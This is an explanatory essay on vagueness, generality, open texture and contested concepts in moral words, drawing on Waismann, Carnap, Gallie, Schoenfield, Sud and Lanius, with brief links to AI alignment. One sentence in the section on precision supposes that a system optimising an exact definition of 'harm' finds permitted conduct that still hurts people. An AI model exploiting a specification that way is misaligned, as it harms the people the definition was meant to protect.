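# The value of vagueness and open texture in moral vocabulary

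## What it means for a moral word to be imprecise

Moral vocabulary is the set of words people use to judge conduct, character and institutions, such as "cruel", "fair", "harm", "neglect" and "decent". Competent speakers use these words every day, but hardly any could define one exactly. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this imprecision is a fault. Lanius (2021) notes in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?* that legal theorists have widely regarded vague language as a threat to the rule of law and most philosophers have treated it as a problem, but that some, including Max Black and Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought it useful. The disagreement now also matters for building AI systems, because developers have to tell those systems, in some form, what counts as harm or fair treatment, and choose how precisely to do so.

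A word can be imprecise in several distinct ways, and an argument for or against imprecision often concerns only one of them. The word "harm" is imprecise in nearly all of these ways.

### Vague, general and ambiguous words

A word is vague if it allows for borderline cases. Suppose a town forbids its residents to harm their neighbours, and a man practises the drums at night. One minute of drumming does the neighbour no harm, but six hours a night for a year plainly does. Some amount in between is a borderline case, which more information would not settle. We could know the decibels, the neighbour's blood pressure and the hours of lost sleep and still not know whether to call it harm.

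The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which are unclear only by some ways of finding out, from absolute ones, which no method of inquiry can settle. Whether a trace of solvent in the tap water harms anyone may be unclear to the residents but clear to a toxicologist, which would make it a relative case. Only absolute cases make a word vague. The difference is hard to see from people's answers alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person gives inconsistent answers. Vagueness would explain both findings, although disagreement alone could also come from ignorance or from people using the word in different senses.

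Vague words generate an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"). For the drummer it runs:

- One minute of drumming does not harm the neighbour.
- If *n* minutes do not harm the neighbour, then *n* + 1 minutes do not either.
- Therefore 131,400 minutes, which is six hours a night for a year, do not harm the neighbour.

The first line is true, the conclusion is false and the reasoning is valid, so the middle line must be rejected. But in classical logic, denying it means accepting that for some number *n* the drumming is harmless at *n* minutes and harmful at *n* + 1, which is very hard to believe about a word like "harm". Soames (2010) lists the main responses in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*. Some theorists hold that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, others that it is true or false but nobody could know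 which, and others that it is true to some degree. On all of these views, the drummer cannot find out at which minute he ought to stop. Marking off a middle zone of doubtful cases does not help much either, since the edges of the zone also seem unclear.

"Harm" is also general: it applies to cases as different as a broken arm, an emptied bank account and a ruined reputation. All three are clear cases of harm, but someone who hears only that a friend "came to harm" learns little. In everyday speech people call such uninformative remarks "vague", which causes confusion. Soames once told a benefits officer that his two children were over 21, and she answered that this was too vague, because cover could in some circumstances run to a child's 26th birthday. But "over 21" has about as sharp a boundary as any ordinary expression. If he had said that the children were toddlers, she would have had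 all the information she needed, even though "toddler" has many borderline cases.

Generality and vagueness are logically independent, as Lanius argues in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* "Prime number" is general but precise, since it covers infinitely many numbers and leaves none in doubt. "Noonish" is specific but vague, since it picks out a short stretch of the day without exact limits. A British statute of 1933, an example Soames takes from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, uses both a precise term and a vague one in a single offence. Parliament made it a crime to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. It defined "child" as anyone under sixteen, which is general enough to cover both newborns and fifteen-year-olds but sets an exact age limit. "Neglect" is vague, and a parent who wonders how old a babysitter must be will not find the answer in the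 text. Lanius thinks that most arguments for the value of vagueness really concern generality. A legislator who wants one word for many kinds of injury needs a general word, which can still be precise.

Ambiguity is also different from vagueness. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Harm" can mean damage of any kind or an injury that wrongs someone, and a surgeon who makes a necessary cut causes harm in the first sense but not the second. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but she cannot settle a borderline case that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, and listeners will assume she is adapting the word for a special purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science nevertheless classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because one vague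 word corresponds to many readings. This is partly right, since "harm" does have many exact readings, or admissible sharpenings, which agree on the clear cases and draw the line at different places among the doubtful ones. But a person who says "harm" does not usually have one of these readings in mind, so asking what she meant will not reveal one.

### Many-sided and contested words

The drummer was an easy example because minutes form a single scale, whereas most harms vary on several. A burn may hurt badly for an hour and a rash mildly for a year. A factory closure may end one worker's career or deprive a hundred workers of a week's pay. Severity, duration, the number of people affected, their consent and the chance of recovery all bear on how much harm there is, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. This makes "harm" a many-sided, or "multidimensional", word. Lanius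 points out that even "heap" has two dimensions, the number of grains and their arrangement, and that most legal terms have indeterminately many.

A word with several dimensions is many-sided in this sense only if no formula settles how to weigh them against each other. One common test counts a person as obese if their body mass index is above 30. The index combines two dimensions, weight and height, but its formula, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, fixes how much each counts. Harm has no such formula, so one could measure the burn and the rash perfectly and still not know which was worse.

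The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the permanent possibility that an unforeseen case will arise in which neither past usage nor the facts decide whether a word applies.

Some disputes have little to do with borderline cases. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) gave that name to concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless dispute about what that use is. His model is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles, with no points, no referees and no end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for swerve, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays the game best. All the supporters revere the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition of teams that showed how the game should be played, but they weigh the features of its play differently.

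Gallie derives seven conditions from this. The concept must credit some valued achievement, and the achievement must be complex, so that people can rank its parts differently. It must also be open to changes that no one can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and must understand something of their criteria. The last two conditions are that every party accepts the authority of a common exemplar, and that one can plausibly claim their competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

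Gallie's last two conditions answer an obvious objection, that people who quarrel over "democracy" are using one word for several ideas and should use several words instead. Gallie lists three candidates: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and the continuous participation of citizens in political life. If "democracy" were simply ambiguous, giving each idea its own label would end the quarrel. Gallie answers that the parties all claim descent from one long tradition of revolt and reform against inequality, so they would still argue about which of the three rightfully continues it. This seems right wherever there is a real common exemplar. His last condition, that such rivalry helps sustain or develop what is being contested, is shakier. Gallie himself asked whether rivalry over the word "democracy" improves democracy or fuels conflict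 between nations, and declined to predict.

A concept is a shared moral idea, and a conception is one particular account of what that idea requires. Gallie finds two conceptions of social justice in common use: that people get what they merit, and that everyone who cooperates gets the means to a worthwhile life. "Harm" does not strictly meet his conditions, because harm is not an achievement. But Gallie also observed that phrases such as "a good husband" take on the disputes about the activity involved. "Harm" plausibly does the same, because people who disagree about what makes a life go well will disagree about what sets it back.

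### Carnap's explication

The standard account of how to make an imprecise word exact comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His procedure, which he called explication, replaces an inexact term with a more exact one for some purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. The first is to clarify informally which use of the old term matters, by giving cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. The second is to introduce the new term with explicit rules for its use.

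Carnap judged the result by four tests, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new term in most of the places where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowable. Biologists found it useful to adopt a concept of fish that excludes whales, which the everyday concept had included.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new term are explicit and leave less open. Carnap liked a comparison due to the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, on which one expression is more precise than another if it admits some of the other's interpretations, but not all, and no new ones.
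- **Fruitfulness.** The new term lets people state many general laws. "Warm" supports few, while temperature in degrees supports a great many.
- **Simplicity.** Between candidates that do well on the other three tests, the simpler wins.

*Explication*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006. A planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight bodies met the definition, but Pluto did not. An explication may therefore overturn cases that everyone used to think clear, whereas an admissible sharpening must preserve them.

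To explicate "harm", a hospital might define it as any injury in its care that keeps a patient in bed for at least one extra day. This definition is simple, fairly exact, and fruitful, since staff can use it to compare wards and find out whether a new procedure reduces the number of such injuries. It does badly on similarity to the ordinary concept because it leaves out humiliation and any pain that passes by evening. That may not matter for counting accidents, but the definition would be dreadful as guidance for a nurse. Carnap could accept both verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains that, on his view, no explication is the correct one, several can coexist for different purposes, and a term that is exact enough for the job needs none.

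The best-known objection to explication came from P. F. Strawson, who wrote in 1963 that to lay down exact scientific rules for an ordinary word is not to solve the typical philosophical problem about it "but to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems came from loose wording, and that nothing is lost when a clearer language removes them. His reply works for some disputes about moral words. If two people quarrel because one uses "harm" to mean damage and the other uses it to mean wrongful injury, clearer language will end the quarrel. But a patient who asks whether the ward harmed him by humiliating him is not confused about a word, and counting his extra days in bed does not answer his question, though a different explication of "harm" might. Brun notes that philosophers also explicate justice, blame, risk and promise, often in ordinary English and without using numbers.

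### The case for precision

There are good reasons to want exact terms. Precision makes claims testable, because nobody can show that a policy has failed to reduce harm until someone has specified what would count as failure. It also exposes mistakes that loose wording hides, as in Carnap's work on what scientists mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few innocent-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that the word covered two ideas. Evidence *E* confirms hypothesis *H* absolutely if it leaves *H* probable enough, *P*(*H* | *E*) > *t* for some threshold *t*; it confirms *H* incrementally if it makes *H* more probable than before, *P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*). If the threshold is 50%, evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms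 it incrementally but not absolutely. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one idea and some for the other, so the absurd result no longer follows. "Harmful" can cause similar confusion, since it can mean leaving a person badly off or making her worse off than she was.

Fair warning matters most where people can be punished. Soames imagines a town council that, after a series of assaults, makes it an offence for children on their way to or from school to accept rides from strangers. A teenager accepts a lift from an old lady she has nodded to several times but never spoken to. Even if she knew the ordinance and the facts perfectly, she could not tell whether she had broken it. An officer or a court must decide, and will thereby add to the law after she has acted. American lawyers discuss such problems under the "void-for-vagueness" doctrine, which lets courts strike down laws too unclear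 to guide the people they bind. *Vagueness in law and language* (Waldron, 1994) examines the problems of meaning behind the doctrine.

People can also agree on a moral word without agreeing on what it means. Two politicians can both sign a declaration for social justice, one with merit in mind and the other with need. Something similar has happened in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want them to or think they should. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of research on language processing to 281 papers, from 2022 to 2025, on socially desirable behaviour in AI. Annotators labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed at, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". "Values" covered preference signals in human feedback, ranked sets of rules, demographic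 correlates, directions in a model's internal representations and much else, so two teams that both report better "value alignment" may have no result in common.

The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so their count partly reflects how researchers write abstracts. But Dönmez and Falenska also read the papers on values, morals and culture closely, and found that many defined their central term loosely, while others took it from an established theory. They conclude that the looseness limits cumulative progress, but add that precision will not settle which values ought to govern a system's behaviour. This last point is surely right, since two people can use an exact definition of "fair" to find where they disagree and still not resolve the disagreement.

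Exact definitions of moral words raise two worries for AI systems. A system that works hard enough to avoid "harm" under an exact definition may find conduct that the definition allows but that still hurts people, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. And if developers write a definition into widely used systems, it may preserve today's understanding of harm after people would otherwise have revised it.

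## Waismann's open texture and whether moral words have it

### The argument of "Verifiability"

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian mathematician and philosopher who moved to Oxford, introduced open texture in *Verifiability*, a paper he gave at a London symposium in 1945. He had previously called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the English phrase came from William Kneale, another speaker at the symposium. Much of the idea came from Wittgenstein. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, points out that Waismann had access to drafts of the *Philosophical Investigations* years before the book was published, and took one of his key examples almost directly from Wittgenstein.

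Waismann's target was verificationism, the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could establish its truth. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, gives a compact version of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. According to verificationism in its crude form, a statement about the world is meaningful only if some set of observations would verify it conclusively.
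2. Nobody can envisage every situation in which a word like "cat" might or might not apply.
3. So no set of rules for using "cat" settles its application in all possible situations.
4. So no set of observations conclusively verifies a statement about a cat, because a later observation may raise a doubt that the rules do not resolve.
5. But "There is a cat next door" is plainly meaningful, so the doctrine is false.

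Waismann imagines going next door to check whether there is a cat. He sees it, touches it and gets it to purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life under conditions in which normal cats stay dead. English speakers have never had to say whether such a creature is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and their past use of "cat" doesn't settle the question.

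Ben-Yami complains that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the cat example does mix two doubts. Someone might wonder whether he has looked closely enough, since the thing on the rug could be a clever toy, in which case looking more closely would help. Or he might know everything about the animal and still not know whether to call it a cat. Only the second doubt concerns open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, therefore advise readers not to put much weight on Waismann's talk of verification. His argument also does not refute milder forms of verificationism, such as the view that observations need only make a statement more or less probable. Open texture is interesting even if the argument fails against its original target.

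His other famous example is gold. In 1945 the characteristic lines in its spectrum seemed to define gold with complete precision. Waismann imagines chemists finding a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. He replies to the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that this is enough to show that the definition is incomplete. People define gold in contrast to other metals and alloys, which serves their present needs, and overlook the other directions in which they have set no limit. Waismann contrasted open empirical concepts with closed mathematical ones, according to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, a study of H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who borrowed the phrase "open texture" for legal rules. Shapiro (2025) thinks this contrast is not quite right, because there are exceptions in mathematics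 too.

Waismann insisted that open texture is not vagueness. He called "heap" and "pink" vague because people's actual use of them fluctuates, whereas people use "gold" quite steadily. Philosophers mostly remember the paper for this contrast: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the first half with "tall". If everyone agrees to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres, the borderline cases disappear, or nearly so. The same rule can illustrate the second half. A man who measures 1.81 metres on Earth may measure 1.85 after some weeks in orbit, because the spine lengthens without gravity. The people who agreed on 1.835 metres were not thinking about astronauts, so their rule doesn't settle whether he is tall. They could then add a clause about where to take the measurement, but other cases they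 hadn't foreseen may still arise.

Vagueness and open texture therefore differ in whether anyone has noticed the doubtful cases. A legislator who worries about borderline cases of "tall" knows she needs to specify a height, but she cannot write a rule to settle a doubt that has not occurred to anyone. This means that careful drafting will not get rid of open texture, but it does not imply that open texture is useful.

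In Shapiro and Roberts's formal definition, a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing about the established use of *P* or the non-linguistic facts determines whether *P* applies to *a*. "Established use" includes attempts to define the word as well as everyday talk. One possible object is enough, so a word can have open texture because of a case that will never come up. This makes open texture very common and, for many words, harmless.

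### What people do when the case arrives

The philosopher Simon Blackburn uses "mother" in his *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy* to show that a term can have open texture without being vague. For most of history people had no trouble saying who a child's mother was, but with egg donation and surrogacy, one woman can now supply the egg, a second carry the child and a third bring it up. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to the new circumstances.

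Shapiro and Roberts trace the trouble with "mother" to a failed presupposition. Speakers assumed that the woman who produced the egg also gave birth and, leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, usually that she brought up the child as well. While this held, nobody had to know which of the three roles made her the mother. Waismann's cat example is similar, since speakers assume that cats stay small and that dead cats stay dead. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that every instance of open texture involves a failed presupposition, but looking for one is a good way to find instances.

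They list three things a community can do. It can simply decide, for instance, that the woman who gives birth is the mother. It can let the word split into several senses, or vary with the speaker's interests, so that a doctor asking about inherited disease means the woman who supplied the egg and a teacher asking who will come to the school play means the woman at home. Or it can coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". People have used all three successfully, but some open texture can remain. "Biological mother" already has an awkward case, because doctors can now put the nucleus of one woman's egg into a second woman's egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and the resulting child inherits a little DNA from the second woman.

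### Whether science finds the boundary

Many philosophers think that gold, Waismann's best-known example, was a poor choice. On the view that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s, "gold" is a natural-kind term. It refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff people ordinarily call gold, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. People would then have to investigate a strange new substance to learn whether it is gold, without having to decide how to apply the word. If its atoms have 79 protons, it is gold, whatever radiation it emits. Chemists already classify gold-198, which is radioactive, as gold for this reason. If Putnam and Kripke are right, "gold" already had a definite boundary, and Waismann mistook ignorance of that boundary for a gap in the word's meaning.

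Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this account, but they reply that it covers only possible worlds whose basic divisions are like those of our own, while Waismann was talking about anything that might happen. They also find it unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term. If the test is whether people intend it to pick out a natural kind, they ask which people. How we classify things also depends on our purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges, and the biologist's purposes are not the only ones that matter. Finally, science does not need words that settle every conceivable case. Biologists want to classify the creatures of this planet, or at least creatures with similar evolutionary histories, and can do without a verdict on a cat that rises from the dead.

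The objection seems to hold for "gold" in nearly all practical cases, since the possibilities it leaves to Waismann are remote. But "planet" shows that nature can soon fail to settle how a word applies. Waismann once gave "a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a simple definition. However accurately astronomers measured Pluto's orbit and mass, they still had to choose a definition in 2006. The objection has no force for words like "chair" and "car", because chairs and cars have no hidden nature for science to discover. Whether moral words have open texture depends a good deal on whether they resemble "gold" or "chair" in this respect.

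### From "gold" to "murder"

Waismann claimed open texture for "most of our empirical concepts", and "murder" is not simply an empirical concept. To see what the extension requires, take a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A machine scans a traveller on Earth, painlessly destroys her body and builds an exact copy on Mars, who remembers her whole life and carries on with it. Has the operator murdered her? The argument that "murder" has open texture would go:

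1. People settled the use of "murder" on cases in which destroying someone's body ended her life, and never had to consider cases in which the two might come apart.
2. Nothing except established use and the non-linguistic facts could determine whether "murder" applies to a new case.
3. In the case of the machine, neither does.
4. So "murder" has open texture.

The first premise is hard to deny. Whether one accepts the third depends on what one thinks a person is. Someone who believes that a person is a soul, or a particular living brain, will say that the facts do settle whether the traveller has died or moved. Someone who thinks that being the same person consists only in physical and psychological facts will probably accept the premise, because the example already includes all of those facts.

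The doubt here is about "kill" and "person", which are largely descriptive words, and it extends to "murder" because "murder" is defined in terms of them. Waismann made a similar point about the word "analytic" in a later series of articles, where he argued that a definition is only as sharp as the terms in it. If cruelty involves suffering, then "cruel" is open wherever "suffering" is. This argument shows that a large part of moral vocabulary has open texture without assuming anything controversial about the nature of morality. But it does not obviously work for "wrong" or "permissible", which have much less descriptive content.

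A more serious difficulty is that the three remedies that work for "mother" seem hopeless for the operator with her finger on the button. If the authorities declare that "murder" does not cover the machine, or the dictionary gives the word a second sense, or somebody coins "transit killing", she still wants to know whether to press it. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, contrasts this kind of question with one about an apple, Kidd's Orange Red, which James Hutton Kidd bred in 1924 and could not classify as orange or red. Even a great lover of apples will not lie awake over whether it is really red, but people do lie awake over whether an act is permissible. They want reasons, which a ruling about usage does not give them.

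The difference from "mother" is smaller than it looks, however. New terms ended the puzzle over which woman was the mother, but if two of the women both want to raise the child, the term "gestational mother" does not settle who should. They can still disagree about who is "entitled" or "responsible". So if a moral question remains after a stipulation, that does not prove that the original word had no gap.

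A case that usage leaves open may still have an answer. Brennan (1977) took this view in *Open-texture of Moral Concepts*. According to the summary in the *Review of Metaphysics* (1978), Brennan held that people can in principle resolve moral disagreements by an inquiry that resembles science in its use of hypotheses, but not by deduction from the criteria for using moral words. If Brennan is right, two senses of "open" need to be distinguished. In the weaker sense, a case is open if past usage and existing definitions do not settle it, and hard moral cases are good evidence of this kind of openness. Shapiro and Roberts's definition also requires that nothing else settles the case. An operator who reasons her way to a correct answer has shown that the question was never open in this stronger sense.

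### If moral words refer stably

The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, they are non-linguistic facts, and they might settle cases that usage does not. Philosophers have debated this mainly for borderline cases, but much of what they say also applies to unforeseen ones. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty gives the typical example of a zygote in an artificial incubator that slowly develops into a child who can survive on its own. At some stage people will give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that it acquires that status at one particular millisecond.

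Schoenfield asks where such vagueness could come from if robust moral realism is true, that is, if moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world and do not depend on how anyone thinks of them. She considers language, our ignorance and the world itself as possible sources, and argues by elimination that the vagueness is in the world.

Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for a second but not for five minutes, and some lengths of time in between are borderline cases. Suppose our community firmly calls a 50-second lapse impermissible, while a community called Liberal, otherwise just like ours, firmly calls it permissible. Is the sentence "A 50-second lapse is permissible" true when Liberal's members say it?

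If it is, a realist cannot say that Liberal's customs make the lapse all right, so their word "permissible" must refer to something slightly different from ours. Schoenfield calls such a view shifty, because small changes in usage shift what the word refers to. She objects to it with a story in which Cheryl and her partner agonise over whether it would be permissible to abort a fetus at 150 days for the sake of a holiday. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They study it all night, find that the usage fits only readings of the word that allow the abortion, and go to bed relieved. It's absurd to find out whether an abortion is permissible this way, though the same method would be sensible for finding out whether a man counts as bald.

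If Liberal's sentence is false, "permissible" keeps its reference when usage changes a little, a view Schoenfield calls rigid. Something other than people's verdicts must then fix the reference, perhaps the word's role in practical reasoning. If this role picks out exactly one property, the word is not vague. Schoenfield argues that if it does not, there would be vague moral words even in a perfect language, which has all and only the predicates needed to describe fundamental reality completely. Their vagueness would then come from the world.

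Ignorance does not explain moral vagueness any better. On Timothy Williamson's theory, "bald" has an exact cut-off, perhaps at 3,832 hairs, and nobody can know it because a tiny change in how people talk would have moved it. This assumes that the word is shifty, meaning that small changes in use change what it applies to, so the anthropologist case is a problem here too. Schoenfield does not try to show that vagueness in the world makes sense. She allows that readers who find it incredible may prefer to give up robust realism or deny that moral words are vague.

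Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, agrees that moral words keep their reference in this way, which he calls being stable, but argues that their vagueness can still come from language. On the theory he adopts, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes best sense of certain inferences, such as the step from "That was wrong" to blaming the person who did it. A community with laxer verdicts but the same practice of blame therefore means the same thing by "wrong" as we do, because its verdicts on particular acts do not help determine what the word refers to.

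The practice of blame may still fail to single out one property. It is wrong to cut off a bystander's arm to save one life and permissible to do it to save a billion. Suppose that saving five is a borderline case, and take two exact properties, *wrong*₁, which amputating to save five has, and *wrong*₂, which it lacks. Sud finds it incredible that it should be determinately more rational to blame people for acts that have one of these properties than for acts that have the other. "Wrong" then has no single referent, although each candidate is sharp. He adds that the perfect language could have a separate name for each exact property, because it need not be one that human beings could speak or learn through blaming each other.

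On this view, moral reality contains a huge number of exact properties that differ by almost nothing. Sud admits that this may not appeal to anyone, but replies that every realist who locates moral vagueness in language has to accept it, whether or not moral words are stable. This is a fair answer to Schoenfield's argument from stability, though it won't satisfy realists who hoped for a simple moral world.

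Others reject different steps. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, defends the shifty view and thinks the anthropologist story assumes too much in supposing that survey data could settle whether "permissible" applies to the abortion. If factors beyond anyone's control also help determine what the word refers to, Cheryl might read every folder and still not know whether it applies. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the view that moral vagueness is ignorance.

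These positions have different consequences for open texture. If Hawthorne is right, an unforeseen moral case has an answer, though perhaps one nobody can find, so there is no gap. On Schoenfield's view there can be a gap, but it is in morality itself, so redefining words can't close it. Sud's view allows a gap in the word, though not for Waismann's reason. If people's verdicts on particular cases never fixed the reference of "wrong", it hardly matters that they gave no verdict on the machine to Mars. The practice of blame can also cover new cases, and it leaves a case open only when several properties fit the practice equally well.

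Schoenfield's argument is mainly about "permissible", and Sud's about "wrong". "Neglect" is less clearly stable. If parents in Liberal say that a 50-second lapse is not neglect, they may just mean something slightly more lenient by the word. Open texture is therefore easiest to defend for moral words with much descriptive content, and hardest for the most general ones.

### Ngo's moral indefinability

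Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses open texture to argue for a much broader claim. In *Arguments for moral indefinability* (2019), he claims that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as people want theories to be. He expects that we will have to lower our standards. We might accept a theory that gives no verdict on some important choices, one that endorses an imprecise claim but rejects every way of making it precise, or even one that applies different principles above and below some arbitrary number of lives.

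One of Ngo's reasons is that human concepts tend to have open texture. Nobody can give an objective definition that separates tables from desks, benches and a big flat rock on stilts, and it is just as hard to say whether viruses, fires, embryos and AIs are alive. He concludes that if moral intuitions rest on concepts like these, the search for an exact definition is probably futile. But tables are a poor example of open texture, since a desk that might be a table is an ordinary borderline case, which more accurate rules would remedy. Nor does open texture show that the search is futile, because people can make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand even if some open texture remains, as Shapiro and Roberts say of technical definitions in science and law.

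His other reason is closer in spirit to Waismann. Moral intuitions evolved under many conflicting pressures to help people coordinate in small ancestral groups, so there is no reason to expect principles drawn from them to give consistent answers to problems on a vastly larger scale. Most people think that killing children is terrible and that not having children is fine, even where the results are roughly the same. Yet they also think that human extinction would be terrible, whether through deaths or a lack of births. It is hard to find one principle behind all these judgements. Ngo adds that anyone who set out to maximise welfare under a precise definition would look for the extreme cases where the definition goes wrong. From his own search, he has come to believe that every exact account of which preferences it is good to satisfy has unacceptable implications, though he says he is only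 moderately confident in his specific claims.

One reader asked how "moral undefinability" would look any different from "defining morality is hard". The two claims differ because a hard problem may still have a solution, but we would expect to see a record of failed definitions in either case. Another commenter accepted most of Ngo's argument but worried about its effects. The commenter thought the word "ethics" was unclear, since it can mean altruism, cooperation, or a person's goals in life, and that a framework centred on indefinability could hide progress on one of these and mask real disagreements. Ngo answered that he was less attached to the idea of one ethics than to one process for producing moral judgements, which could use different methods in different cases.

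The most damaging comment on *Arguments for moral indefinability* appeared under an accidental repost of it. Ngo rejects defining morality as whatever an idealised version of a person would believe after long reflection, because there is no single idealised version and different ones could end up with very different beliefs. The commenter agreed that there are many, but asked why that was an objection. If a person finds each way of idealising her broadly acceptable at the outset, she can pick one and accept that some of the choices along the way will be arbitrary. This applies Shapiro and Roberts's first remedy, a plain decision, to the whole of morality, and it seems to show that an answer can be precise without being unique. But the commenter also granted that a being produced by one such process might find those produced by another morally horrifying. This differs from the case of "mother",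 where people can settle who counts by decision partly because nobody is horrified by the alternatives.

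## Whether vagueness itself does useful work

Moral words are imprecise in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which kind of imprecision makes them useful. In "Vagueness Has No Function in Law" (2001), the philosopher Roy Sorensen argued that, in law at least, it is never vagueness. Colour words illustrate his general point. A person who calls a sweater red does not have to check whether it is scarlet, because "red" is general. A word that covered the same range of shades but stopped at an exact wavelength would usually save her just as much trouble. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, Sorensen asks whether borderline cases serve any function or are only side effects of conversation, like the echoes that people indoors learn to ignore.

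Sorensen's argument about law uses the distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. A legislature that forbids "neglect" leaves many doubtful cases to the courts. Some are relative, and it makes sense to leave these to a judge because she can settle them once she hears the evidence. But nobody can settle an absolute borderline case, so Sorensen sees no point in passing it to a judge who is no better placed to answer it than the legislature. Because she may not decline to answer, she has to declare that a father did or did not neglect his child when nobody could know which, and Sorensen concludes that she must answer insincerely.

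Sorensen believes that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, so that "neglect" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. Most philosophers reject this view, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a judge also can't discover the answer to a borderline case if there isn't one.

### Lanius's test

In *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, Lanius turns this suspicion into a test for ordinary language. Anyone who thinks vagueness is useful has to supply an argument of this form:

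1. Some result *X* is desirable.
2. Vagueness is a suitable means of bringing about *X*.
3. So vagueness has instrumental value.

The second line has to be true of vagueness itself, which for Lanius means borderline cases, the lack of a sharp boundary, or susceptibility to the sorites paradox. It isn't enough that vague words bring about *X*, since another feature of those words may be responsible. Lanius gives the example of someone pinning up her hair with a pen, where the pen's colour does nothing to hold the hair in place.

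Lanius takes from the legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson the further principle that value passes from ends to means, but not to the necessary consequences of those means. In *Marry me a little*, the legal philosopher J. J. Moreso gives an example of why value does not spread to everything a good thing entails. A firefighter who rescues an old lady from a burning building does something good, and the rescue requires a fire, but this doesn't make the fire good. So even if every useful moral word had to be vague, its vagueness might still be worthless.

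Lanius finds nine arguments in the literature for the value of vagueness and thinks they all fail, each for at least one of three reasons.

Some people confuse fuzziness in a thing with fuzziness in the word for it. Waismann observed that no exact number of raindrops describes his blurred view of the rain. That is true, but what he sees is clearly rain, not a borderline case. The argument that we need vague words because the world is fuzzy makes the same mistake. Nobody can say exactly where the Zugspitze in the Alps begins, but it is clearly a mountain.

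Others count vagueness as valuable when it is merely harmless or unavoidable. Suppose Ann asks Bob to fetch her blue book from the library. They disagree slightly about which books are blue, but her description still helps him find it faster than if he had searched at random. They would have done better still if they had agreed exactly on "blue". Similarly, someone who hears that an earthquake killed 324,542 people may remember a year later only that it killed "many". Perhaps human memory has to store things vaguely, but the benefit comes from dropping the details, which a precise phrase like "more than 1,000" also does.

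The most common mistake is to credit vagueness with benefits that come from another property. Kees van Deemter, a computer scientist who wrote a book in praise of vagueness, imagines an emperor whose diamond has been stolen by one of his thousand eunuchs. The only witness says that the thief was tall, so the emperor can start with the tallest eunuch and work down, which is quicker than searching in random order. But this works because height comes in degrees, and he could rank the eunuchs just as well if "tall" had an exact cut-off at 170 cm. Lanius makes a similar reply to the claim that exact words would force people to measure things constantly. They would need to measure only near the boundary, where a vague word would leave them unable to decide anyway. He also rejects the idea that borderline cases help children learn to talk. Children do stretch the few words they know, but mostly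 to things that the words clearly don't fit.

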